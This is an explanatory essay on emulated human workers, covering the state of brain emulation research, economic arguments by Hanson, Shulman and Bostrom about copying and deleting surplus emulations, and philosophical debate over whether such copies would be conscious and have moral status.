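# Emulated workers whose labour is no longer needed: rights, deletion and copying

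## What an emulated worker is and how near the technology is

An emulated worker is a human mind that runs as software and works for pay or as someone's property. The idea depends on whole brain emulation, a program that reproduces a particular scanned brain closely enough to behave as that brain would, with the same memories and skills. Nobody has built such a program for a human, or a faithful one for any animal, but philosophers, economists and lawyers have already argued about emulated workers. An employer could copy one in moments, put the copies to work and erase them when the work ran out, and it is unclear whether erasing them would be closer to making them redundant or to killing them.

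*Mind Children* (1988), by the roboticist Hans Moravec, was an early popular account of the idea. In it, a robot surgeon replaces a patient's brain, bit by bit, with a computer model of the tissue it removes. The economist Robin Hanson applied the idea to the labour market in a 1994 essay, *If Uploads Come First*, arguing that employers would copy good workers many times and that wages would fall. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, both then at Oxford, published a technical roadmap for whole brain emulation, and researchers still use its definitions.

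### From a brain to a running program

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers record and map an animal's brain. While the animal is alive, they record its neurons' activity with electrodes or with fluorescent indicators that light up when a cell is active, because wiring alone doesn't show how strongly or how fast each cell responds. After the animal dies, they fix the brain with chemicals to preserve its structure, cut it by machine into slices some tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice with electron microscopes. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and human proofreaders correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

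Modellers next give every neuron in the map a set of equations. In one of the simplest versions, the leaky integrate-and-fire unit, a cell adds up the signals that reach it, gradually loses the charge it has gathered, and fires if the total crosses a threshold. More detailed versions track the ion channels in the cell's membrane. Modellers tune the equations until the simulated cells fire as the living ones did. Finally, they connect the model to a robotic or virtual body that gives it sight and touch and carries out its movements, and they compare its behaviour with the animal's.

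Present methods of mapping a brain destroy it, so the biological original would be dead before the emulation started.

Zanichelli and colleagues, following Sandberg and Bostrom, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood episode that the diary omits, it will probably make up an answer. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. A chatbot that a law firm trained on a lawyer's old contracts and emails would also be a simulation, however good its drafting.

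*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the report's companion website (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), also sets a minimum standard. A model must cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses (the junctions between neurons), distinguish types of cell and run at the time scale on which neurons fire. A model that meets this standard is only a candidate. How faithfully it matches the living brain is a further question, and the field has no agreed way to measure this.

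### Saving, pausing and copying

At any instant a running emulation is a very long list of numbers: the charge on each cell, the strength of each synapse, and whatever else the model tracks. The program computes the next list from the present one and from what the senses deliver. If x(t) is the list at time t and u(t) the incoming signals, the emulation's whole life consists of repeating one step,

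x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t)),

where F stands for the model's equations. Nobody can read the full state of a living brain out, or write it back in. With software both are routine.

A saved state is a copy of x(t) written to disk, from which the emulation can start again. It computes nothing and has no experiences while stored. Loading it on two machines creates two workers with the same past. Their states match at first but drift apart as soon as they receive different signals, and this growing difference is called divergence. An emulation's speed depends on its hardware. A computer twice as fast runs the worker's day in half the time, and the worker would find out only by looking at an outside clock.

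Suppose a firm holds one saved state of a contract lawyer, the trade in Hanson's 1994 example. On the first of March it loads that state and starts a running copy, an emulation that a computer advances step by step, with its own continuing stream of thought. By the next March the copy has a year of clients, drafts and office quarrels behind it, none of which are in the saved state. The firm can then pause the copy or delete it. Pausing halts the computation but keeps the copy's current state, so the lawyer could resume in mid-sentence ten years later with nothing lost. Deletion also erases the current state. The firm could still start the lawyer again from the old saved state, but that lawyer would think it was the previous March. Deletion therefore destroys whatever the copy has experienced since its last save, which is a year in this case but would be a day at most if the firm made nightly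 backups.

Now suppose that the firm started 1,000 copies from that one saved state on the same morning. Each has since had a different year, and the firm now needs only 100 lawyers. Deleting the other 900 would erase a combined 900 years of experience, though the firm could still start last March's lawyer again from the saved state whenever it liked. Pausing them would keep everything, but the firm would have to store 900 separate minds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model needs one to three petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). The 900 would therefore fill roughly 900,000 to 2.7 million terabytes, unless the firm found a way to store only how each copy had changed since the saved state.

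### How far the science has got

The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, an adult fruit fly about 140,000, a mouse about 70 million and a human about 86 billion.

Mapping has made the most progress. Researchers published the worm's connectome in 1986 and have since completed maps of the adult fly's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that over the same period the cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from about $16,500 to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Recording is far behind, and no experiment has captured the activity of every cell in a whole brain in any species. The best recordings cover about 80 percent of the larval zebrafish brain and about half the worm's neurons, for minutes or hours at a time, often with the animal's head clamped in place.

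The worm is the clearest example of why a wiring map may not be enough to predict behaviour. Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring map predicted, because some signals travel outside the synapses. Four decades after the first map of the worm's wiring, there is still no working emulation of a worm.

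The State of Brain Emulation Report's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a Glance* (2025), identifies the main barrier as a shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms. It estimates that animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies, bees and small fish, could be emulated "within the decade" at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In the essay *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons, the report's project lead, estimates three to eight years and a cost on the order of $100 million. He says the dates are based on conversations with experts and guesses from trend lines.

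### Eon's fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, seemed to have beaten that forecast. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) announced that his company had a virtual fly with "91% behavior accuracy", but he did not say what the figure measured. An accompanying video showed the fly crossing a sandpit, stopping to groom off dust and eating a slice of banana, with a flickering brain shown beside it. Millions of people saw the posts.

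Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described how the company had joined three pieces of earlier work: a model of the fly brain by Philip Shiu and others, which applies leaky integrate-and-fire equations to the fly connectome; a separate model of the fly's visual system; and NeuroMechFly, a virtual body with 87 joints. The system runs in a 15-millisecond loop. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, and the brain model computes a response. The program then reads a few descending neurons, the cells that carry commands from brain to body, and turns their activity into instructions such as "go forward" or "turn". The body moves, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

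Most of the objections concern those instructions. The virtual body could already walk, because its controllers had learned to imitate real flies before Eon connected a brain to them. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord, turn commands into leg movements, and Eon modelled none of them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that with a body this capable, even random signals could pass for fly behaviour. The foundation, which works on methods for validating brain emulations, says the model's neurons should instead be tested for firing in the patterns and rhythms of a living fly's, whether or not the virtual fly reaches the banana. It also says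 a true upload should carry the memories or synaptic strengths of an individual animal.

Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who has long advocated preserving brains for eventual uploading, called the video misleading. He wrote that fly research most lacks a catalogue of the electrical and molecular dynamics of every type of neuron and synapse. He expects it to take many years, possibly decades, to complete. He wants uploading to succeed, so his objection probably does not come from general scepticism.

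An experiment soon supported the critics. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington attached a model of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and successfully trained the combination to walk by trial and reward. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceding that his company's fly is "not a full blown copy". The two set-ups differ because Brunton's team trained the link between brain and legs, while Eon says it chose its links by hand. Still, a fly body that walks is clearly not proof that a fly's brain controls it. There is better evidence for Shiu's original brain model, which predicted, without any body, which neurons respond to sugar and which drive grooming.

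Andregg acknowledges that the model's synapses never change, so the fly cannot form long-term memories. This matters more for emulated labour than the dispute over walking, because deleting the fly and restarting it from a saved state would lose almost nothing. The lawyer would have a year of memories to lose only if the emulation could learn.

Researchers have also mapped the nerve cord that Eon left out. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* describes a connectome of more than 166,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a male fly. The connectome appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in a journal in September 2026. A modeller could in principle use it to trace a command from the brain down into the cord, but would still need recordings to learn how each cell behaves.

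### Mice and people

Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That looks very optimistic. The largest dense map of mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre and contains about 120,000 of the animal's 70 million neurons. The largest dense map of human brain is about the same size, and proofreaders have finished 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Mapping can be done slowly on dead tissue, but recording neural activity requires a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep whole-brain recording of mammals out of reach for the foreseeable future. Modellers would therefore have to infer how most cells behave from their structure and chemistry, and nobody has yet shown that this works.

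Running the model is a lesser problem, but still a substantial one. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University ran a network of 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. It ran at 1/120 of natural speed, taking about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain time. They guessed the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron five to ten times fewer synapses than a real one has. Schons estimates that a human-scale run on better hardware would need about 20,000 processors, so the firm's 1,000 lawyers would need 20 million.

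He estimates that a first convincing mouse emulation will cost about a billion dollars and arrive some time in the 2030s, and that a human one will cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He adds that either could cost ten times as much, and that the human one could take another 20 to 50 years. Hayworth estimates that human emulation will take many decades, perhaps centuries. AI has already sped up part of the work. One tracing system from Google cuts human proofreading about eightyfold. Schons doubts that the whole process will speed up as much, because chemistry limits how fast anyone can fix, cut and handle tissue. His argument is strongest for the laboratory stages. Tracing cells and fitting equations are computer work, and could speed up a great deal more.

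None of these dates is for an emulation of a particular person. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains to build one. A generic emulation would have no particular person's memories and no training in contract law. The firm needs the knowledge and habits of one lawyer, and recovering those from a single brain is harder.

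## Why employers would make copies and then stop needing them

Hanson argues that if a firm could scan one good contract lawyer and run her mind on a computer, we should expect a great many copies of her, provided only that copying was cheap and legal and somebody was willing to lend the money. The same conditions explain why employers wouldn't want most of the copies for long.

### The contract lawyer's wage

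*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) starts with a lawyer who is already an emulation and doesn't mind whether there are more of her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start with only her skills. Hanson supposes she would agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. For a working copy, he reduces this to whether its wages, plus interest on any savings it started with, reach some minimum.

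The savings hardly matter if lawyers earn enough. A lender can advance the copy the price of its hardware, and the copy can repay the loan and still have its minimum left. Write w for the yearly wage, c for the yearly cost of hardware (loan repayments, power, cooling) and m for the least that the original would want a copy to have left over. A copy is then worth making whenever

w ≥ c + m.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that c is $15,000 and m is $5,000, so the threshold is $20,000, and that contract lawyers earn $160,000. The first copy earns nearly $140,000 more than the threshold, and so does the second. Only falling pay gives the lawyer a reason to stop making copies. If the wage halves each time the number of lawyers doubles, it reaches $20,000 when there are eight times as many lawyers as before. At least seven in eight would be copies, and probably more, because few human lawyers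 could live on that wage and many would have left.

Hanson concedes that most emulations might refuse to copy themselves on these terms. Their refusal wouldn't protect anyone's pay, because a few willing lawyers could supply as many copies as the market would take. His argument requires only enough willing lawyers that they can't collude to keep wages up. The wage then settles near the lowest that any capable lawyer would accept for her copies, and copies of that lawyer do much of the work. The argument suits contract law because a client whom one copy has served well knows what to expect from the next, though in creative work a million similar minds may be a handicap.

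Wages stop falling early if no capable emulation thinks a copy is worth making at the going rate, meaning that m in the formula is high for everybody. Otherwise they fall until any further cut would make workers too unproductive to cover even their reduced living costs. Hanson expects wages to approach this lower limit, because the emulations with the smallest m would make the most copies and lenders would seek them out.

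Hanson used the word "eviction" for a copy losing the computer it runs on because it has run out of money. In his example, someone makes a copy to attempt a venture that will probably fail but would pay very well if it succeeded. When the venture fails, the copy can't pay for its hardware. Hanson thought that some people would dread this as death and others would mind it no more than forgetting a drunken party, and that the relaxed attitude would spread.

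Low wages would make eviction common even among copies that had taken no gambles. In the example, m matters only when the lawyer decides whether to make a copy. Once the copy exists, it can keep running as long as its wage covers c. A copy earning $20,000 has $5,000 to spare, so a 30 percent pay cut would leave it unable to pay for its hardware. A human lawyer earning $160,000 would still have $112,000 after the same cut.

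### A fresh copy for every task

An employer might also delete copies that were still profitable. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) notes that people work unevenly because they tire, lose concentration, get bored with repetitive jobs and sleep. An employer who saved an emulation's state regularly could find the moment at which it worked best. For each short job, the employer would start a copy from that saved state, let it do the job, then delete it and give the computer to another fresh copy. If a job needed preparation, one copy could read the documents first, and the employer could start the rest from its saved state.

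Shulman thought that this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than about an hour. He gives no calculation, so the figures here are only illustrative. If a worker is awake two thirds of the time and works at an average of 60 percent of her peak while awake, she averages 40 percent of peak over the whole day. A computer that always runs a fresh copy at its peak would produce 2.5 times as much. If every job takes an hour, it would also end 24 copies a day. The middle row of the table shows a gentler schedule, in which the employer replaces the worker after 16 waking hours instead of letting her sleep.

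| Schedule on one computer | Average output, as a share of peak | Output relative to one continuous worker | Copies ended in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker who sleeps and carries on | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| A new copy every 16 hours | 60% | 1.5 | about 548 |
| A new copy every hour | 100% | 2.5 | 8,760 |

Switching from the 16-hour schedule to the hourly one raises output by two thirds and the number of endings sixteenfold. An employer who paid nothing for each ending would still choose the hourly schedule.

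The firm that needs 100 contract lawyers could in principle do the same work with 40 computers on the hourly schedule. It would then end about 350,000 copies a year, far more than the 900 it is now wondering about. The figure of 40 assumes that all the firm's work divides into one-hour jobs that a fresh copy can begin at once. If each copy spent the first 15 minutes reading the file, the gain would drop from 2.5 times to less than 1.9, and at 36 minutes there would be no gain. The schedule might suit checking a lease against a standard form, but not negotiating a merger over three months, unless each copy left extremely good notes for the next.

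Shulman expected larger gains from training. An employer could train thousands or millions of copies of one worker by different methods and test them all. It would keep the best as the starting point for the next round and delete the rest to free their computers. The gains would accumulate with each round, whereas hiring a fresh mind for each job raises output only once. The employer could use the same process to test changes to the emulation software that imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic alterations. Shulman says most of these changes would probably leave the copies impaired or mentally ill.

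These methods work best on copies that don't object to deletion. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and he argues that such groups would take over an unregulated market. Suppose an hour's work at peak sells for $10. A computer running an ordinary worker earns $4 an hour on average, and one running a series of fresh copies earns $10. Lineages that accept deletion can therefore keep bidding for computers after the rent has passed $4, while ordinary workers have to drop out, even if nobody persecutes them. With wages already close to the cost of hardware, an advantage much smaller than 2.5 to 1 would have the same effect.

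Hanson accepts the deletions but doubts that employers need the superorganism. In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argues that short-lived copies of a single mind lose what each might have learned on its own job, and that there may be no easy way to merge what different copies have learned. The version that is best on average may be worse at every particular job than a specialist. He also thinks that ordinary contracts could achieve most of what Shulman expects from loyalty. An emulation could agree before copying that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay, much as farmers have long faced starvation if their land yielded too little. His point about learning is strong for law, where much of a lawyer's value is what she remembers about the client. But it only limits how much of the work short-lived copies could do, since most trades have some jobs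 that need no memory of the last one.

### Working lives of an hour, a day or a century

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), a book-length forecast of an economy of emulations, or "ems", gives a large role to short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs". A worker makes a spur at the start of the working day, and the spur has stopped or retired by the end of the day. Many of its tasks take about an hour as the spur experiences it. Hanson estimates that spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, which is close to the invented example, and that they would do most of the work in the economy.

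In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says that emulations would typically run at 1,000 times human speed. An hour for the spur would then last 3.6 seconds for anyone outside, so a computer on the hourly schedule would end a copy that often.

Some copies would go on to have careers. Hanson thinks these might last about a century of the worker's own time, until the mind had grown too inflexible to compete with younger ones and had to retire to a slower speed. Most workers would be near their most productive age, which he puts at 50 or more. Employers would train one copy and then multiply it, so most workers would be created already trained, with memories of being beginners. In trades that need many similar workers, Hanson expects employers to create whole teams together, and each team to end or retire together. The 1,000 lawyers who all started on the same March morning would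 be roughly this kind of team.

Nick Bostrom reaches similar conclusions in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), mainly by considering sleep. He suggests that it might be cheaper to erase a tired worker at the end of the day and load a rested one than to pay for a night's computing. Many emulations might therefore live for only one day of their own time. The replacement would remember nothing of the day's work, so employers would not do this daily to workers who depend on long trains of thought, such as someone writing a book. A trained shop assistant or customer service agent, however, might need to remember new things for only 20 minutes. Bostrom adds that employers could also reset workers in sensitive posts often enough to deny them time to plan a conspiracy.

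Such frequent resetting would stop emulations from getting better at their jobs, so Bostrom expects employers to keep a few on a learning track. These would run for years, including time for sleep, with coaches and assessors, and the best would serve as templates for millions of new copies a day. *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, says that copying is so cheap that it will often be convenient to make a copy and later turn it off.

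### Why a copy becomes surplus

An employer may stop needing a copy because its task is finished, demand has fallen, its skills are out of date, or something better or cheaper can do the job. The reason strongly affects what the employer would lose by deleting the copy and whether anyone is likely to want it again.

An employer may stop needing a copy because the copy has finished its task. The employer knew from the start that it would need the copy for only an hour or a day, and the copy has only that much experience of its own. This is the normal end for Hanson's spurs and Shulman's peak-state copies. It would account for most of the endings in either forecast because there would be so many short tasks.

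When demand falls, a firm may have 1,000 emulated lawyers and work for only 100. The lawyers are as good as ever, each has a year of her own experience, and the work may come back, so the firm has a commercial reason to pause some of them. Like human workers in a slump, they could take a pay cut, but only down to the cost of their hardware.

The firm could also fill its 100 positions by keeping whichever copy had learned most during the year and starting 99 more from her present state. Then 999 of the original thousand would have no job, rather than 900. The main reason to keep more of the originals is that each knows her own clients, which is another example of Hanson's point about learning.

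Outdated skills would make whole families of copies surplus at the same time. Shulman (2008), in *“Evicting” Brain Emulations*, a post in an online debate with Hanson, imagines millions of programmers copied from one woman, Alice, all expert in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of a man called Bob, who know the new one, will do the work for less. An employer might retrain a human worker in Alice's position, because a replacement would need training too. But teaching 1,000 copies a 300-hour course takes 300,000 hours of computing, while teaching one copy and duplicating her takes 300. The old copies, earning subsistence wages, couldn't pay for the course themselves. So the better an emulation's trade is suited to copying, the less reason anyone has to retrain a particular copy.

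A copy can also become surplus because a better worker replaces it, even if neither the copy nor demand has changed. This happens to the losers in Shulman's training trials, and to last year's template once this year's is slightly more productive. Cheaper AI would have a wider effect. An employer who replaces worse emulated lawyers with a better one still wants emulated lawyers. If AI could do the same work for less than c, the firm would have no commercial use for any of the 1,000 copies, including the 100 it had meant to keep, or for the saved state they all came from.

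### How far the assumptions hold

Employers would start making copies only once an emulation costs less to run than a person costs to hire. An emulation that needed 20,000 processors, each rented at $2 an hour, would cost $40,000 an hour. That price would have to fall 200-fold to match a lawyer who costs $200 an hour, and more than 20,000-fold to reach the $15,000 a year in the example above. The price of computing has fallen by factors like these before, but over decades.

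Hanson's argument also depends on competition among those willing to be copied. A copy family with no serious rival in contract law could keep its wages up by limiting its own numbers. Hanson allows for this, suggesting that some families would decide centrally how many copies to make. He compares trained emulations with software, which sells for far more than the cost of one more copy because the developer has to recover what it spent. Even if employers paid high prices, though, whoever funded the training would try to collect the difference, and the copies might still earn little more than the cost of their hardware. In *The Age of Em* he expects almost all wages to be within about four times that cost by the time 1,000 people have been scanned for the labour market. A lawyer at the top of that range could survive quite a deep pay cut, so copies would face a constant threat of eviction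 only if wages were near the bottom of it.

Governments might not allow free copying. Hanson expected strong opposition to "machine-people" who undercut human wages, and thought politicians would do better to tax copies than to ban them. Without a world government or a strong treaty, he argued, a ban in one country would only delay emulation until another allowed it. Shulman makes the same point about rules against deletion. If an economy of disposable copies doubled every few weeks, a country that refused to have one would soon be far behind in wealth and military power. This argument depends on the extraordinary growth rate. Countries with shorter working weeks and higher minimum wages have long traded with less protective ones without giving up their rules, and at ordinary rates of growth a country could probably protect copies too, at some cost. In the discussion attached to *Superintelligence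 18*, one participant proposes that each copy family should have a fixed income and support its own members, so that careless copying would not impoverish anyone else. Another replies that any such scheme needs an authority strong enough to enforce it on everyone.

The copies might also resist. Shulman asked why millions of Alices who knew their employer was about to evict them wouldn't turn to politics or violence, allied with all the other emulations who expected the same treatment. He concluded that investors would lose their property unless they had reliable ways of controlling their workers. In a reply the next day, *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap* (2008), Hanson listed some: using devices to track and disable hardware due for repossession, replacing copies gradually so that rebels can't coordinate, and scattering copies that will become obsolete together. He also suggested training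 each family in several ways, so that one new programming language wouldn't make the whole family obsolete. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of *The Age of Em*, also predicts conflict over endings, but points out that a copy with only enough computing time for its task would have little chance to plan a rebellion. That seems right for spurs, but it is much less reassuring about lawyers who have had a year to get to know one another. An employer who feared them would have another reason to prefer short-lived copies.

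Hanson's assumption about AI has aged worst. He supposed that when emulations arrived, other AI would be less than halfway to human ability, leaving a long period of high demand for emulated labour. In a footnote to the 1994 essay, he remarked that the computers of the day might already have been good enough for a slow AI contract lawyer, but the software was missing. AI systems now draft and review contracts and do much other skilled work, while a human emulation is still about twenty years away on Schons's hopeful dates. AI systems also need far fewer processors than a simulated brain. Even in Hanson's forecast, the age of emulations might last only a year or two of calendar time, and Bostrom expected it to be brief because emulated researchers would soon design something better. If something better comes before emulations, that age may not happen at all.

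Emulations would run on the same hardware as AI, so they could still compete wherever a human mind did a job unusually well for its cost. A client might insist on one particular lawyer's judgement, or a statute might require a human mind to approve a contract. Jobs like these would support between a few copies and a few dozen. A firm that wanted 1,000 contract lawyers in 2050 would probably rent software instead. If it had already made the copies, they would all become surplus at once, and accepting lower pay wouldn't keep them employed once the software cost less than their hardware.

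## How to decide whether an emulated worker has moral status

A firm with 1,000 emulated lawyers but work for only 100 could delete the other 900 like any unwanted software, unless the lawyers have moral status. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky borrow a definition from the philosopher Frances Kamm, under which a being has moral status if it counts morally in its own right, so that some ways of treating it are wrong for its own sake. A firm may have good reasons not to burn a painting, but those reasons concern the people who own or enjoy it. If the lawyers have moral status, the firm owes something to the lawyers themselves.

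### What could give a copy moral status

Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss two main grounds for moral status. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences, such as feeling pain. Sapience, or personhood, is a set of abilities that go with higher intelligence, including self-awareness and responding to reasons. On a common view, a mouse has some moral status because it is sentient, and a human adult has more because she is also sapient. Other philosophers base moral status on interests, meaning that things can go better or worse for a being, or on social relations, such as being somebody's child or colleague.

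An emulated lawyer would show her sapience at work by reading leases, changing her advice when a colleague pointed out a clause she had missed, and planning her week. If the firm told her that it was about to delete her, she would probably make a good case against it. She would also have social relations, including clients who ask for her by name and colleagues she has fallen out with. She would remember the original's family too, but whether they are her family depends on whether she is the same person as the original.

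The lawyer's behaviour is much weaker evidence of sentience, because a system might behave as if it were in pain without feeling anything. She clearly has interests if that only requires having a goal and pursuing it, but if it requires a life that feels good or bad to her, she has them only if she is conscious.

Most of the dispute is therefore about consciousness, though a few people could decide whether the emulated lawyers have moral status without knowing whether they are conscious. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe a possible being that is sapient but feels nothing, and they leave open whether it would have any moral status. Someone who thinks we owe respect to rational agents as such, as some followers of Kant do, might say it would.

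We normally take other people to be conscious partly because they behave as we do and their brains are built like ours. A chatbot trained on the lawyer's emails shares only her behaviour. An emulation also has the organisation of her brain, in a different material, so the evidence for its consciousness is stronger. But this holds only if the brain model is producing the behaviour, which anyone judging the lawyers' status would need to check. Eon's virtual fly walked convincingly because the ability to walk was already built into its body, and a firm could similarly make up for a poor emulation by having a language model write its contracts.

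### The argument from gradual replacement

Functionalism is the view that having a mind depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. If functionalists are right, a faithful emulation is almost certainly conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers leans this way. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), he argues that although nobody knows how a computer could produce experience, nobody knows how neurons do it either, so our ignorance is no reason to favour neurons.

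His main argument comes from an earlier paper, Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.) He imagines replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips, a few at a time, until none are left. The argument runs as follows:

1. A chip could do everything that a neuron does for the rest of the brain. Replacing every neuron would therefore change neither how the parts affect one another nor how the person behaves.
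2. If the all-silicon brain has no experiences, then at some point during the replacement they either stopped suddenly or faded away.
3. They would not stop suddenly.
4. They would not fade while the person went on thinking and behaving exactly as before.
5. So the all-silicon brain has experiences.

Chalmers rules out a sudden stop in experience because one neuron, or even a few molecules inside it, would then make the difference between rich experience and none, and no known law of nature involves a jump like that.

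To rule out fading, Chalmers describes a man, Joe, who is halfway through the process and watching a basketball game. If Joe's experiences have faded, he sees tepid pink where he used to see bright red shirts, and his throbbing headache is now a twinge. But his brain is organised as it always was, so he still exclaims about the bright red and complains of a throbbing headache. He would be wrong about nearly everything he was feeling, despite being sane and attentive. Chalmers accepts that people can make mistakes of this kind, since some blind patients insist that they can see, but their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not.

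So far the conclusion covers a brain made of chips, but the lawyer is a program running on racks of processors. Chalmers extends the conclusion to programs by imagining that tiny clerks replace the chips, each following one neuron's rules. The clerks then take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of every neuron's state, until a single clerk does all the work. Chalmers argues that the original pattern of cause and effect survives among the records, and that the experiences survive with it. A processor updating a long list of numbers does roughly what the last clerk does. The step from chips to a program is harder to accept than the step from neurons to chips, and it is the only one some critics reject.

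Chalmers quotes a version of the replacement story by John Searle, a philosopher who argued against machine minds of this kind for decades. In Searle's version, the patient finds that he is going blind as the chips go in. He tries to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient's horrified thoughts would have to correspond to some change in his brain, but the remaining neurons fire as before and the chips do what the missing neurons would have done. That seems right, unless thoughts can be independent of the brain.

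Mogensen (2025) has a better reply in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. He treats consciousness as vague, as baldness is, and so denies that experience must either stop suddenly or fade. Suppose that a vivid experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and that only brain tissue can produce it, much as only H2O can be water. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that what produces it is still a brain. Halfway through, there is no fact about whether Joe has his old vivid experience, but he definitely doesn't have a duller one. Joe is therefore never definitely mistaken about a faded experience, and replacing any single neuron doesn't switch his consciousness off.

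Mogensen's reply shows that someone who already thinks consciousness needs neurons can keep that view without absurdity, but it gives nobody else much reason to adopt it. It also requires that in some possible cases there is no fact of the matter about whether someone is in agony, which many people will find as hard to believe as Joe's mistake. Mogensen reports the philosopher Ned Block's objection that calling Joe healthy because his brain is organised normally assumes that organisation is what matters. Chalmers needs an independent reason to think Joe would notice the fading, and he hasn't fully supplied one.

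Even if the lawyer is conscious, what she calls mild boredom might feel to her like something else. Chalmers has a second argument against this possibility, in which a switch moves a patient back and forth between a neural circuit and its silicon duplicate. If the two gave different experiences, an apple he was looking at could appear to change from red to blue and back without his noticing. Chalmers once thought this was the stronger of his two arguments, but according to Mogensen he now prefers the one about Joe.

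### From the same experience to the same standing

Under Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings that function alike and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if they are made of different materials. If the lawyer does feel what a human in her position would feel, the firm therefore can't count her feelings for less because they occur in a data centre. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare rejecting the principle to racism. Bostrom's earlier *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2001) calls a moral preference for biology "carbon-chauvinism". A companion principle covers how a being came to exist, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that even people who oppose human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same moral status as any other baby.

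As Bostrom and Yudkowsky say themselves, the principle assumes that the experiences are the same, so it can't help prove that a computer has any.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. There could be artificial beings that don't differ from humans in any relevant way, and those beings would deserve similar consideration. They argue that only psychological and social differences are relevant in themselves. Running on silicon would therefore justify giving an emulated worker less consideration only if it changed how she thinks, feels or relates to others.

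This argument is safe partly because it concludes little. It covers possible artificial beings, including any grown from living tissue, so it would hold even if no computer program could ever be conscious. To apply it to the 900 lawyers, we must also assume that these emulations do not differ from humans in any relevant way. Critics of machine consciousness say that emulations lack conscious experience, which would be a highly relevant difference.

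### Searle, integrated information and biology

*Can Computers Think* rejects what Searle calls "strong AI", the view that any physical system with the right program, inputs and outputs has a mind. In his best-known counterexample, a man who speaks no Chinese is shut in a room with a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. He produces perfect replies by matching symbols but understands none of them. Searle concludes that following a program is never enough for understanding, though he accepts that a machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. On the replacement argument, he holds that experience can fade while behaviour stays the same.

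Searle also pointed out that a simulated storm makes nobody wet. Chalmers agrees, but replies that a simulated computer really does compute. The dispute is over whether consciousness depends on material, as wetness does, or only on organisation, as computation does. The Chinese room argument doesn't settle this. It is hard to believe that a man shuffling symbols could give rise to a second mind that understands Chinese, but it would be about as hard to believe that a hundred billion cells exchanging chemicals could have a mind if we didn't know that they do.

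Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, leads to a more precise objection. Tononi identifies consciousness with integration, meaning how much the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they would do separately. The amount, called phi, depends on which physical components can influence which others. Neurons in the cortex feed back on one another densely, whereas a transistor in an ordinary processor influences only a few neighbours, and the wiring is the same whether the processor is running an emulated lawyer or a spreadsheet. On this theory, even a faithful emulation of a lawyer would have almost no consciousness.

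Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch allow that a brain made of chips could be conscious if the chips were physically connected like neurons. But they reject the step from chips to the lone clerk, because the clerk's records don't physically act on one another as neurons do. Their view oddly implies that the firm could load one saved state onto two kinds of hardware and get one conscious lawyer and one unconscious lawyer, with no difference in their work or in what they said about themselves.

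The theory is very controversial. Critics have shown that, by its measure, a large enough grid of simple logic gates that does nothing useful would be more conscious than a human, and Tononi accepts that result. Anyone who finds it absurd also has reason to be less confident in the theory's conclusions about computers.

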